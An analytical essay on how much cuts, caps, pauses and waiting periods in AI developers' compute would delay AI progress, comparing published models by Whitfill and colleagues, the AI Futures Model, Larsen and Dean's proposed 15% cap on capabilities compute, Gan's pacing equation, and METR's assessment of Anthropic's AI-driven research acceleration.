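The assumption about software matters most here. At the 1.4-fold hardware rate, it changes the delay from 2.3 years to almost ten, whereas for a one-off halving it changed the delay by only two months.

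The evidence for full proportionality is weak. Whitfill and colleagues start from the observation that OpenAI's R&D compute and the length of the tasks its models could complete both grew at steady rates. Because both rates were steady, we can't tell from them how growth in task length would respond if compute growth slowed.

They also tested the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that task length rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the link between compute and capability when software stays the same, but it doesn't test whether fewer experiments would slow software progress. They don't regard the results as decisive.

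Better training data is another possible source of progress. Epoch AI points to a year when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than techniques that help only in large runs. Developers could keep improving their data during a compute freeze, but only if they could still pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so a cut in their total budgets could slow software progress even if they kept all their chips running.

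The delay also depends on the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year and the freeze doesn't slow it, the delay to the three-order milestone shrinks from 2.3 years to ten months. If it only doubles each year, the delay grows to 3.7 years. The delay is also proportional to the distance to the milestone, which is often only a guess. If the milestone turns out to be four orders of magnitude away instead of three, the delay is one-third longer.

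A developer might slow its spending growth without freezing spending. If spending grew twofold a year instead of 3.5-fold, while chips improved 1.4-fold a year, the same milestone would arrive about eight months late if software progress were unaffected, or 17 months late if it slowed in proportion.

A temporary spending freeze has the same effect as a one-off cut once growth resumes. After a year in which compute grows 1.4-fold instead of fivefold, the developer has 72% less compute than planned. That puts it 5.6 months behind if software progressed normally, or 9.5 months behind if software progress depends wholly on compute and had time to adjust. Even in the second case, the delay is shorter than the year-long freeze because chips continue to improve.

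### Chips that are already running

So far, we have assumed that a given percentage cut in spending removes the same percentage of compute. That can be true for a developer that rents its chips, because rent pays for the whole fleet. But a cloud company's capital spending pays only for additions to its fleet, so if it halves its purchases, the chips it bought earlier keep running.

If a company with one unit of chips plans to buy two more in a year but buys only one, it ends the year with two units instead of three, a third below plan. The plan would have tripled its stock, which is how fast Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025. At that rate, making up the shortfall takes about 4.4 months, compared with 7.6 months if half of the whole stock had disappeared.

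If purchases stay below plan by a fraction x, then after t years the stock as a share of the planned stock is

1 − x(1 − 3^(−t))

The old chips become a smaller part of the planned total each year, and the shortfall approaches the full percentage cut.

| Lasting cut in purchases, relative to plan | Behind after one year | Behind after two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 months | 2.1 months | 2.4 months |
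| 50% | 4.4 months | 6.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 90% | 10.0 months | 17.6 months | 25.2 months |

These figures cover only compute. If software progress continued at threefold a year, unaffected by the spending cut, effective compute would grow ninefold a year and all of the figures would halve.

The first-year delay from a 50% cut depends only slightly on how fast the stock would have grown. It is 4.1 months if the stock would have quadrupled and 4.6 months if it would have grown 2.6-fold. With faster growth, new purchases make up more of the stock, so a cut removes a larger share of it, but the owner also catches up sooner.

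The table also assumes no chips wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says AI hardware generally lasts several years and that retirements probably have little effect on the total stock. In a stock that triples every year, chips more than three years old account for less than 4% of the computing power. After a deep and lasting cut, old chips would make up much more of the stock, so their retirement would matter more.

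Freezing the purchasing budget therefore has a delayed effect. If a company's stock of computing power has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. Spending the same amount again on chips that are 1.49 times as good adds about as much computing power as the company already has, so the stock still doubles in the first year. It grows by about 75% in the second year and 63% in the third, and growth gradually approaches the 49% that comes from better chips alone. For a company that buys its chips, the 1.4-fold or 1.49-fold annual growth assumed for a spending freeze is therefore too low in the early years.

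Projects already under way further delay the effect of a spending cut, since large data centres take years to build. Benjamin Todd, discussing a possible crash in AI stocks, argued that past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. He said a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to slow that growth, and by then new advances might have attracted more investment. Todd also noted that share prices could crash without investment falling much, though this had become less likely as companies borrowed more to pay for compute.

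Long-term contracts make a developer's spending slow to fall. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on such contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). About $417 billion of that is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take about 14 years to spend the full amount.

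A developer that wanted to halve its compute bill would have to renegotiate such contracts, let them expire or find someone else to take the capacity. If another AI company took it, the first developer would fall behind but the industry would lose no compute. Industry-wide progress depends on the total stock of chips and how developers use it, not on one company's budget.

If many developers cut spending at once, the price of a chip-hour would probably fall, which would shorten the delay. A developer that halved its spending while prices fell by 20% could still afford 62.5% of its old compute, so its delay at 15-fold growth would be 2.1 months rather than 3.1. Developers would get the lower price only on new rental agreements, because a long-term contract may fix the price.

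### Moving compute from customers to research

Developers use the same kinds of chips for R&D and for serving customers, so they can shield research from a cut by serving customers less. If R&D's share of compute rises from r to r′ during a cut of fraction x, the compute left for R&D, relative to its old level, is

(1 − x) × r′/r

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and running models for users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer with an even split could keep its R&D compute unchanged after a 20% cut in total compute by raising R&D's share to 62.5%, but users would then get 40% less. After a 50% cut, keeping R&D compute unchanged would leave none for users.

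Shifting only part of the customers' compute to R&D still shortens the delay. If total compute halves and R&D's share rises from 50% to 75%, R&D loses only 25% of its compute, while customers lose 75% of theirs. The delay at 15-fold growth then falls from 3.1 months to 1.3. An outsider who saw only the 50% cut in total compute would overestimate the delay by a factor of more than two.

Developers differ in how much compute they could shift this way. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about 40% of its 2025 compute budget on serving customers, so it could have moved at most that much. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute ran Claude on other companies' cloud services, and developers may be unable to reassign such compute to research. If so, Anthropic could have hidden a cut of about 30%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario in which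 capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, so at most 45% could be moved to protect research.

Shifting compute away from customers reduces revenue. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If 40% of that compute served customers, as in 2025, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $5. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, so a developer with fewer chips for customers would probably lose sales. It would have less money for the next year's compute, and a one-off cut could become a growth cut. A developer could make this shift for a few months to finish an important model, but it would be hard to sustain for years.

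Developers can also protect a training run by cutting other research. If half of compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, those runs use about 5% of the total. After a 50% cut, a developer could keep them at full size by giving them 10% of the remaining compute. The next model might arrive on time, but the developer would have less compute for the experiments behind later models. The first release after a cut is therefore a poor measure of how much the cut slowed progress.

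Compute can also move the other way. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, but a smaller share went to R&D than in 2024. The $5 billion it spent on R&D in 2024 was about 74% of its reported $6.8 billion cloud bill. If R&D's share of compute fell from 74% to 50%, R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold while the total grew fourfold. That is 32% less R&D compute than under the old split, even though total spending more than doubled that year.

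## Published estimates of the delay

Published estimates of how long a compute shortage would delay AI progress range from about one year to seven. Most of these figures come from three analyses. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues forecast what would happen if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly. In July 2026, researchers used a simulation called the AI Futures Model to estimate how much a company would slow down if it lost 90% of its R&D compute. In November 2026, two researchers at AI Futures Project, the group behind that simulation, estimated the effect of letting companies use only 15% of their compute to make AI more capable.

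### Slower growth in compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. To work out how much of that growth depends on compute, Whitfill and colleagues start from

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of software, so AC is effective compute. They leave the function F open at first. If g stands for a growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, then

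g_Y = γ (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is an elasticity. When effective compute rises by 1%, the time horizon rises by γ%.

Software improves through experiments, and in the ideas equation of the previous section its growth settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g, and the equation becomes

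g_Y = γ (1 + λ/β) g

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is 2.2-fold, not 2.5-fold.

The result holds only if γ is constant, which requires F to be a power law. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is, partly from OpenAI's history. They reconstructed the company's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, with some guesswork about which chips it used and what it paid for them. Compute and time horizon both grew nearly exponentially, at almost the same rate.

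Their more direct test compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Software hardly varies within a family, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

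A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 90.6% of the variation left after allowing each group of points its own starting level (R² = 0.906). The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the larger models less text per parameter. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR tracks. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the 2022 scaling law. This raised R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling off remained.

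Thirty data points from only two families are weaker evidence than thirty independent points would be, and they do not show how much software progress would slow if developers ran fewer experiments.

The fitted γ is 0.454, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, compared with about four under the formula from Ho and colleagues. Given how fast compute and time horizons grew, this γ implies that software improved about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, is too wide to settle any dispute about software progress, but the estimate has the advantage of including gains from training after pretraining.

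### The forecast for OpenAI

To turn the equation into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of FLOP a dollar buys keeps growing at its past rate. On these assumptions, compute growth roughly follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows.

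| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week time horizon at 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month time horizon at 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month time horizon at 80% success | About 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slow growth. If the growth rate drops to a third at the start of 2028, a milestone that was then one year away takes three years and arrives two years late, while one that was three years away takes nine and arrives six years late. Models always have shorter time horizons at 80% success than at 50%, so in 2028 they would be further from a one-month horizon at 80%.

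The forecast is very sensitive to the bend at the top of the data. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows. This raised R² slightly, to 0.972, and increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. They conclude that their main figures are lower bounds if returns diminish. Nobody can estimate these delays to within a few years from the present data, since a slight curve in 30 points more than triples one of them.

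Adding human researchers to the model matters much less. If labour gets about two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, so hiring accounts for little of the time horizon's past growth and can't make up for much lost compute. The appendix counts only human labour. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster, and Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a future in which such systems keep accelerating progress without more compute.

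The model also treats OpenAI as if it worked alone. Much of a company's software progress comes from methods that others discovered. If OpenAI's compute growth slowed while its competitors' did not, it could still copy some of their improvements, and its delay would be shorter than the forecast.

Later evidence counts against the assumption that time horizons grew steadily. Epoch AI found that their growth sped up in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. The formula from Ho and colleagues implies that time horizons grow more than sevenfold a year, doubling about every four months. If compute grew steadily throughout, each increase in compute began to lengthen time horizons by more, and a ratio averaged over 2018 to 2025 is too low for recent models.

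A faster trend could remove some of the predicted delays. If time horizons doubled every four months from late 2025 instead of every seven, OpenAI would reach a horizon otherwise expected in mid-2029 around the end of 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute began. Longer horizons would still be delayed, because OpenAI would reach them after 2028. But if the faster growth came mainly from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level, it may not last, and the older seven-month trend could be the better guide.

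### A tenfold cut in R&D compute

In the July 2026 analysis, a company's R&D compute suddenly falls tenfold and stays at the lower level, with equal percentage cuts to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. The researchers compared this company with one whose compute stopped growing but did not fall. In their median result, the company with a tenth of the compute takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

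They had to change the AI Futures Model to get this result. Like several other models, it had defined effective compute as

E = C × S

where C is all the training compute a company has used so far and S is the efficiency of its current software. C is a stock, an amount that builds up over time. A cut reduces a flow, the amount of compute the company can use each day, and there is no good way to translate that into a change in C.

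Dividing C by ten exaggerates the slowdown because it makes the company's best model suddenly much worse, although the company still has the model and can go on improving it. The alternative is to leave C alone and let it grow more slowly. But then each new method multiplies all the compute the company has ever used, as if an algorithm discovered next year could improve a training run that ended last year. Progress continues at nearly the full rate of software improvement, and the cut appears to slow it by only about half or less.

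The researchers instead made effective compute accumulate from a flow:

dE/dt = T × S

T is the number of FLOP the company puts into training each year. A better method raises the value of later training but not of past training. Immediately after the cut, effective compute grows a tenth as fast as before. Growth then partly recovers, because better software makes each new FLOP add more effective compute, until effective compute grows as fast as software improves.

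### Why the slowdown is sixfold

The final slowdown depends on how much research suffers and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the model, the growth rate of software is proportional to

R/S^β

R is research effort, which comes from experiment compute and human and AI labour. The term S^β is the difficulty of finding further improvements, and β has the same role as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation.

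Both companies reach the same capability, E, but the one that lost compute gets there later. N is how many times slower it is progressing when it reaches E than the other company was when it reached E.

Effective compute grows at the rate T × S/E. Since E is the same for both companies and T is ten times lower for one of them, N would be 10 if they had equally good software. But the smaller company has spent longer improving its methods, so its software is better by some factor q, and

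N = 10/q

The same slowdown must appear in software, because software and effective compute now grow at the same rate. Research effort is lower by a factor r, and the better software is harder to improve by a factor q^β, so

N = r × q^β

Replacing q with 10/N gives N^(1+β) = r × 10^β, and therefore

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If the elasticity is one-half, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of √10, or 3.2. If β is also 1, N is the square root of 31.6, or 5.6. At any given capability, the smaller company's software is 1.8 times as efficient as the larger company's. Further improvements are also 1.8 times as hard to find, and the smaller company has 3.2 times less research effort, so its progress is 5.6 times slower.

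The table shows N for other assumptions.

| Fall in research effort (r) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 3.2-fold | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 5-fold | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

The slowdown always lies between r and 10. If ideas never got harder to find, only the loss of research effort would matter. If they got harder extremely fast, better software could not compensate for lost compute, and progress would slow by a factor of 10.

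The same reasoning applies to smaller cuts, with the size of the cut replacing the 10. With an elasticity of one-half and β equal to 1, halving a company's compute and then freezing it makes progress about 1.7 times slower than freezing it without the cut.

### How firm the sixfold figure is

There is little evidence for the values of r and β. The researchers estimated the elasticity of software progress to experiment compute by polling AI researchers. An earlier forecast, also based on interviews and surveys, assumed that multiplying experiment compute by 10 multiplies research effort by 2.5. No leading developer has lost most of its compute and published the effect on its research, so these numbers are informed opinion.

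Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which affects the estimate of β. If software has improved quickly for a given growth in research compute, ideas can't be getting harder to find very fast. Whitfill and colleagues' steady-state relation gives a rough idea of the effect. With an elasticity of one-half and research compute growing fivefold a year, twofold annual software progress implies a β of 1.2 and a 5.9-fold slowdown. Threefold annual progress implies a 5.1-fold slowdown, and tenfold progress implies a 4.3-fold slowdown. This calculation ignores growth in labour; including it would raise both β and the slowdown.

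The timing of the cut makes little difference to the slowdown factor. With the other assumptions at their median values, the factor ranged from 5.2 to about 6 across different levels of capability. The median was about five for a cut two years before AI could fully automate coding.

The simulation treats all training as one continuous run that never restarts. But a company may need to train a new model from scratch to use a new design, and that takes far longer with a tenth of the compute, so the real slowdown could be somewhat larger. It could also be smaller, because the simulation reduces every kind of R&D by the same percentage, while a real company would drop its least promising experiments first. An elasticity that is accurate for a 20% cut in compute may not hold for a 90% cut, which could leave a company unable to run some experiments at a useful scale.

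The delay caused by a sixfold slowdown depends on how long the work would otherwise take. If a company with frozen compute would need one year to reach a milestone, a company with a tenth of that compute would need six years and arrive five years later. If the first would need two months, the second would need a year and arrive ten months later. One reader of the analysis ran a related simulation in which a leading developer loses 90% of its present and future compute and an attack also damages the chip supply chain. In the simulation, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived about 7.5 years late, but only six months late if the loss came when its training was nearly complete.

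The five-year delay for a milestone one year away is much longer than the ten months that the simple formula gives for a one-off 90% cut in compute. This is mainly because compute resumes its old growth in the formula but never recovers in the July analysis. Even the company with more compute moves more slowly than developers do today, because its own compute is frozen.

If less compute slows progress, releasing unused compute should speed it up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses this argument to criticise Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while both countries kept building data centres. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes progress five times as fast, a collapse of the deal in 2033 would make progress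 25 times as fast as without a pause. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so a year of progress could take less than a day. The paper is right that progress would speed up, but its 2040 figure applies a rule estimated for one tenfold increase to four of them in a row.

### A cap on capabilities research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they use their compute, have outside auditors check the figures, and limit the share used to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on that share, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

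The cap covers experiments on algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, the training of more capable models, and the internal use of AI for any of these. It also covers research that improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosures with a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19% for customers, 4% for programs that check for misuse and 4% for other research, with 7% idle. Cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 15% would remove 77% of that company's capabilities compute.

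The company would keep all its chips and could use the freed ones to earn money from customers or to study safety. Its total compute would keep growing, and the amount of compute in the 15% share would grow with it. A cap is therefore much closer to a one-off cut than to a freeze, so the simple formula for a one-off cut provides a check on the estimate.

| Yearly growth | Delay from a 77% cut |
|---|---|
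| Compute fivefold, software threefold and unaffected | 6 months |
| Compute fivefold, software slowing in proportion | 11 months |
| Compute threefold, software slowing in proportion | 16 months |

A year is within this range, so it is a reasonable figure if software progress depends heavily on compute. The last two rows apply only if software has had time to fall behind as far as compute has, which would not yet have happened if the intelligence explosion began a few months after the cap.

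Treating compute as a flow further shortens the delay for milestones that are already close, because the company keeps everything it trained before the cap. Suppose effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year without the cap, and software improves as before. The cap then delays a milestone that was one month away by about two months, and one that was a year away by about six months. A cap that starts late therefore delays a given milestone less.

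The estimate also depends on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research when the cap begins. A company that already serves many customers may start with a smaller share. If its share fell from 50% to 15%, the simple formula would give a delay of 5 to 9 months at fivefold growth in compute, instead of 6 to 11.

### Enforcing the cap

A cap works only if auditors can tell capabilities research from everything else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. The company could, for instance, describe capabilities research as safety work or use outside computers that the disclosure doesn't cover. They argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company could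 report 15% while using 21%, which would shorten the delay by almost a quarter.

Companies could exploit some loopholes without filing false reports. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 forerunner of the proposal, warns that companies could generate large amounts of training data before the limits take effect. They could also buy data that an outside firm generated for them. The post recommends banning companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Otherwise, compute officially used to serve customers would still help improve the next model.

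That earlier version set minimum shares instead of a maximum. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, whose results they would have to publish. Publication would discourage them from using the safety share for capabilities work, since competitors would get the results too. This left at most 5% for capabilities, but AI Futures Project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share 10%.

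### Other ways to buy time

Most of the disagreement about the cap is over whether another measure would produce a more useful delay. AI Futures Project admitted in August that a constant limit on the share of compute delays progress mostly at fairly low levels of capability. It considers delay more valuable later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. A limit tied to the measured risk of each system could slow progress at that later stage instead.

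According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Dario Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Alek Westover replies in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a dangerously capable model is safe, so developers under pressure to continue would win approval on weak arguments. Westover also compares waiting for a threshold to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

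Amodei has also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Two groups have estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's simulation.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
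| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| One pretraining run postponed by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Postponing a pretraining run has an even smaller effect because the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this effect.

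These results agree partly because they come from the same simulation, so they don't independently confirm each other. But they suggest that a 15% cap would cause several times as much delay as the waiting period Amodei proposed, though a longer wait would narrow the difference.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would also rather restrict the internal use of new models than cap compute. elifland and romeo (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that they think caps are about as good or slightly better, but that they may change their minds. A cap slows progress immediately, while a rule that only older models may do AI research has more effect later, when AI does more of that research. They would combine the two if that were politically possible.

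### What a year's delay would be worth

A cap in one country may delay the rest of the world by less. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods.

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely fail to prevent AI from taking control from humans, and they want governments to use the time to agree on stronger and more lasting limits.

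Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt, about whether the benefit would come from the delay at all. In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Also cutting capability research, under the best rule tested, lowers it by at most one more percentage point. If the probability starts at 25%, the first policy lowers it to 14%, and cutting capability research again lowers it by at most one more point.

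Those results come from a model with chosen parameters, in which a regulator limits how long any capability may be delayed. The small benefit of cutting capability research therefore doesn't show that a much longer delay would be useless. It does suggest that how a company uses the reallocated compute could matter more than a short delay. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company could give nearly all of the freed compute to customers, and safety research would then gain little.

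### Different questions, different delays

The three analyses' estimates differ so much mainly because each assumes a different change in compute. After a cap, compute resumes growing from a lower level, so the delay approaches a fixed length. When growth slows, the delay increases with the distance to the milestone. When compute falls and never recovers, the distance matters even more, and the result is meaningful only as a speed of progress.

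Part of the gap between the forecasts would remain even if everyone analysed the same compute cut, because the forecasts are based on different assumptions about software progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress depends entirely on experiment compute in the long run, so growth in the time horizon would eventually fall towards zero if compute stopped growing. In the AI Futures Model, AI researchers can keep improving software after compute stops growing.

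| Analysis | Change in compute | Compared with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028 | Growth at the 2018–2025 rate | One-month time horizon arrives 4 years late at 50% success and 7 years late at 80% |
| AI Futures Model, July 2026 | R&D compute falls tenfold and then stays frozen | R&D compute frozen without a cut | Progress about 6 times slower |
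| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | Capabilities research limited to 15% of compute from January 2027, while total compute keeps growing | No cap | Intelligence explosion begins about 1 year late |

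## When AI does part of the research

The delay formulas so far assume that effective compute grows at a fixed yearly rate. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, that rate rises as models improve, and the delay depends on when a cut happens as well as its size.

The faster progress is, the less time it takes to make up a shortfall. At 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a one-off halving takes 3.1 months to make up. If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, growth would be 225-fold a year and the same halving would take about 1.5 months. But a cut also slows the research that would have sped up progress, so a lasting cut does more damage the earlier it starts.

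### The pacing equation

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an equation that allows for both effects, and it also appears in the related papers *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock*:

dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). A developer has total compute K and uses a share x of it for capability research, so xK is research compute. The function φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with capability because better models do better research. The elasticity ε is how strongly the pace of progress responds to research compute.

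With ε at 0.5, halving research compute slows progress to 71% of its previous pace, since 0.5^0.5 is 0.71. A tenfold cut slows it to 32%, so the same progress takes 3.2 times as long. The AI Futures Model, which also includes the loss of compute for training runs, gives a larger, sixfold slowdown.

These multiples apply if research compute stays at its new level. In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months, half of it normally goes to capability research, and a model at the top of the scale (1) makes research ten times as productive as one at the bottom (0). Without restrictions, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and progress speeds up so much that the halfway point comes at about month 15. The inputs are mostly assumptions or judgments by AI Futures Project, not measurements.

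If the research share falls from x₀ to x at the start and stays there, the arrival date moves from T₀ to T, where

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here γ is ε times the growth rate of compute. Halving the research share delays the milestone by 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1. A 90% cut delays it to about 33 months. Multiplying 18 months by 1.4 and 3.2 would overstate these times, at 25 and 57 months, because compute keeps growing after the cut. For very distant milestones, the delay from halving approaches six months, which is also what the simple formula gives when compute quadruples every year and drives all progress.

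The arrival formula does not include the function φ, so two people can disagree about how strongly AI speeds up research and still agree about the delay, as long as they expect the same arrival date without a cut in compute. Stronger feedback matters because it brings that date forward. If the whole stretch took nine months instead of 18, halving research compute would delay its end by 2.7 months.

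The gap in capability can be large even when the delay is short. At month 18, when the unrestricted developer reaches a capability of 1, the developer with half the research compute is at 0.44. It reaches 1 about four months later.

The next table applies the same equation to changes made at the start and at month 15.

| Change | Delay if made at the start | Delay if made at month 15 |
|---|---|---|
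| One-year pause in capability research, while total compute keeps growing | 5.2 months | 10.6 months |
| Lasting 50% cut in research compute | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Total compute stops growing for good | 13.7 months | 0.3 months |

A year's pause at the start delays the work by much less than a year, because compute quadruples in the meantime and research then runs twice as fast. The same pause at month 15 causes a longer delay, because only three months of work remain and the developer has little time to benefit from the extra chips. A lasting cut causes more delay if it comes early, because it affects more of the work.

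A developer can also use the extra chips for work other than capability research. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that starts a year late can follow the original path exactly one year behind while using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The compute growth that shortens the delay also makes a pause harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival that secretly breaks a joint pause needs 12 months to catch the leader at first, but less than six after two years of compute growth.

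### Where the exponent comes from

Gan assumes that ε is 0.5. The sixfold slowdown is based on a poll of AI researchers, which is no stronger as evidence than Gan's assumption. An older forecast of the same kind implies an ε of 0.4.

Another common formula multiplies research labour by research compute, each raised to a power:

research pace ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, credits it to Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research). With an exponent of 0.45, the same research takes 2.8 times as long if compute is cut tenfold and labour doesn't change.

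Company budgets provide some indirect evidence about the exponents. In a formula of this kind, a company gets the most from its money by spending on labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about Tadepalli's post, cites Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If those companies divide their budgets well, the exponent on compute is above one-half. But the companies, too, can only guess at the best division, and much of their R&D compute goes into training and data rather than experiments.

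The exponent may also rise as AI does more of the work, because AI agents need compute to run. If agents supplied all the labour, the exponents on labour and experiments would add up to one, so a company that halved both its agents and its experiments would halve the speed of its research. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, since half as many agents can usually do more than half the useful work.

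### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how strong the feedback is now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

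The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the slope increased 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

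METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

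Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

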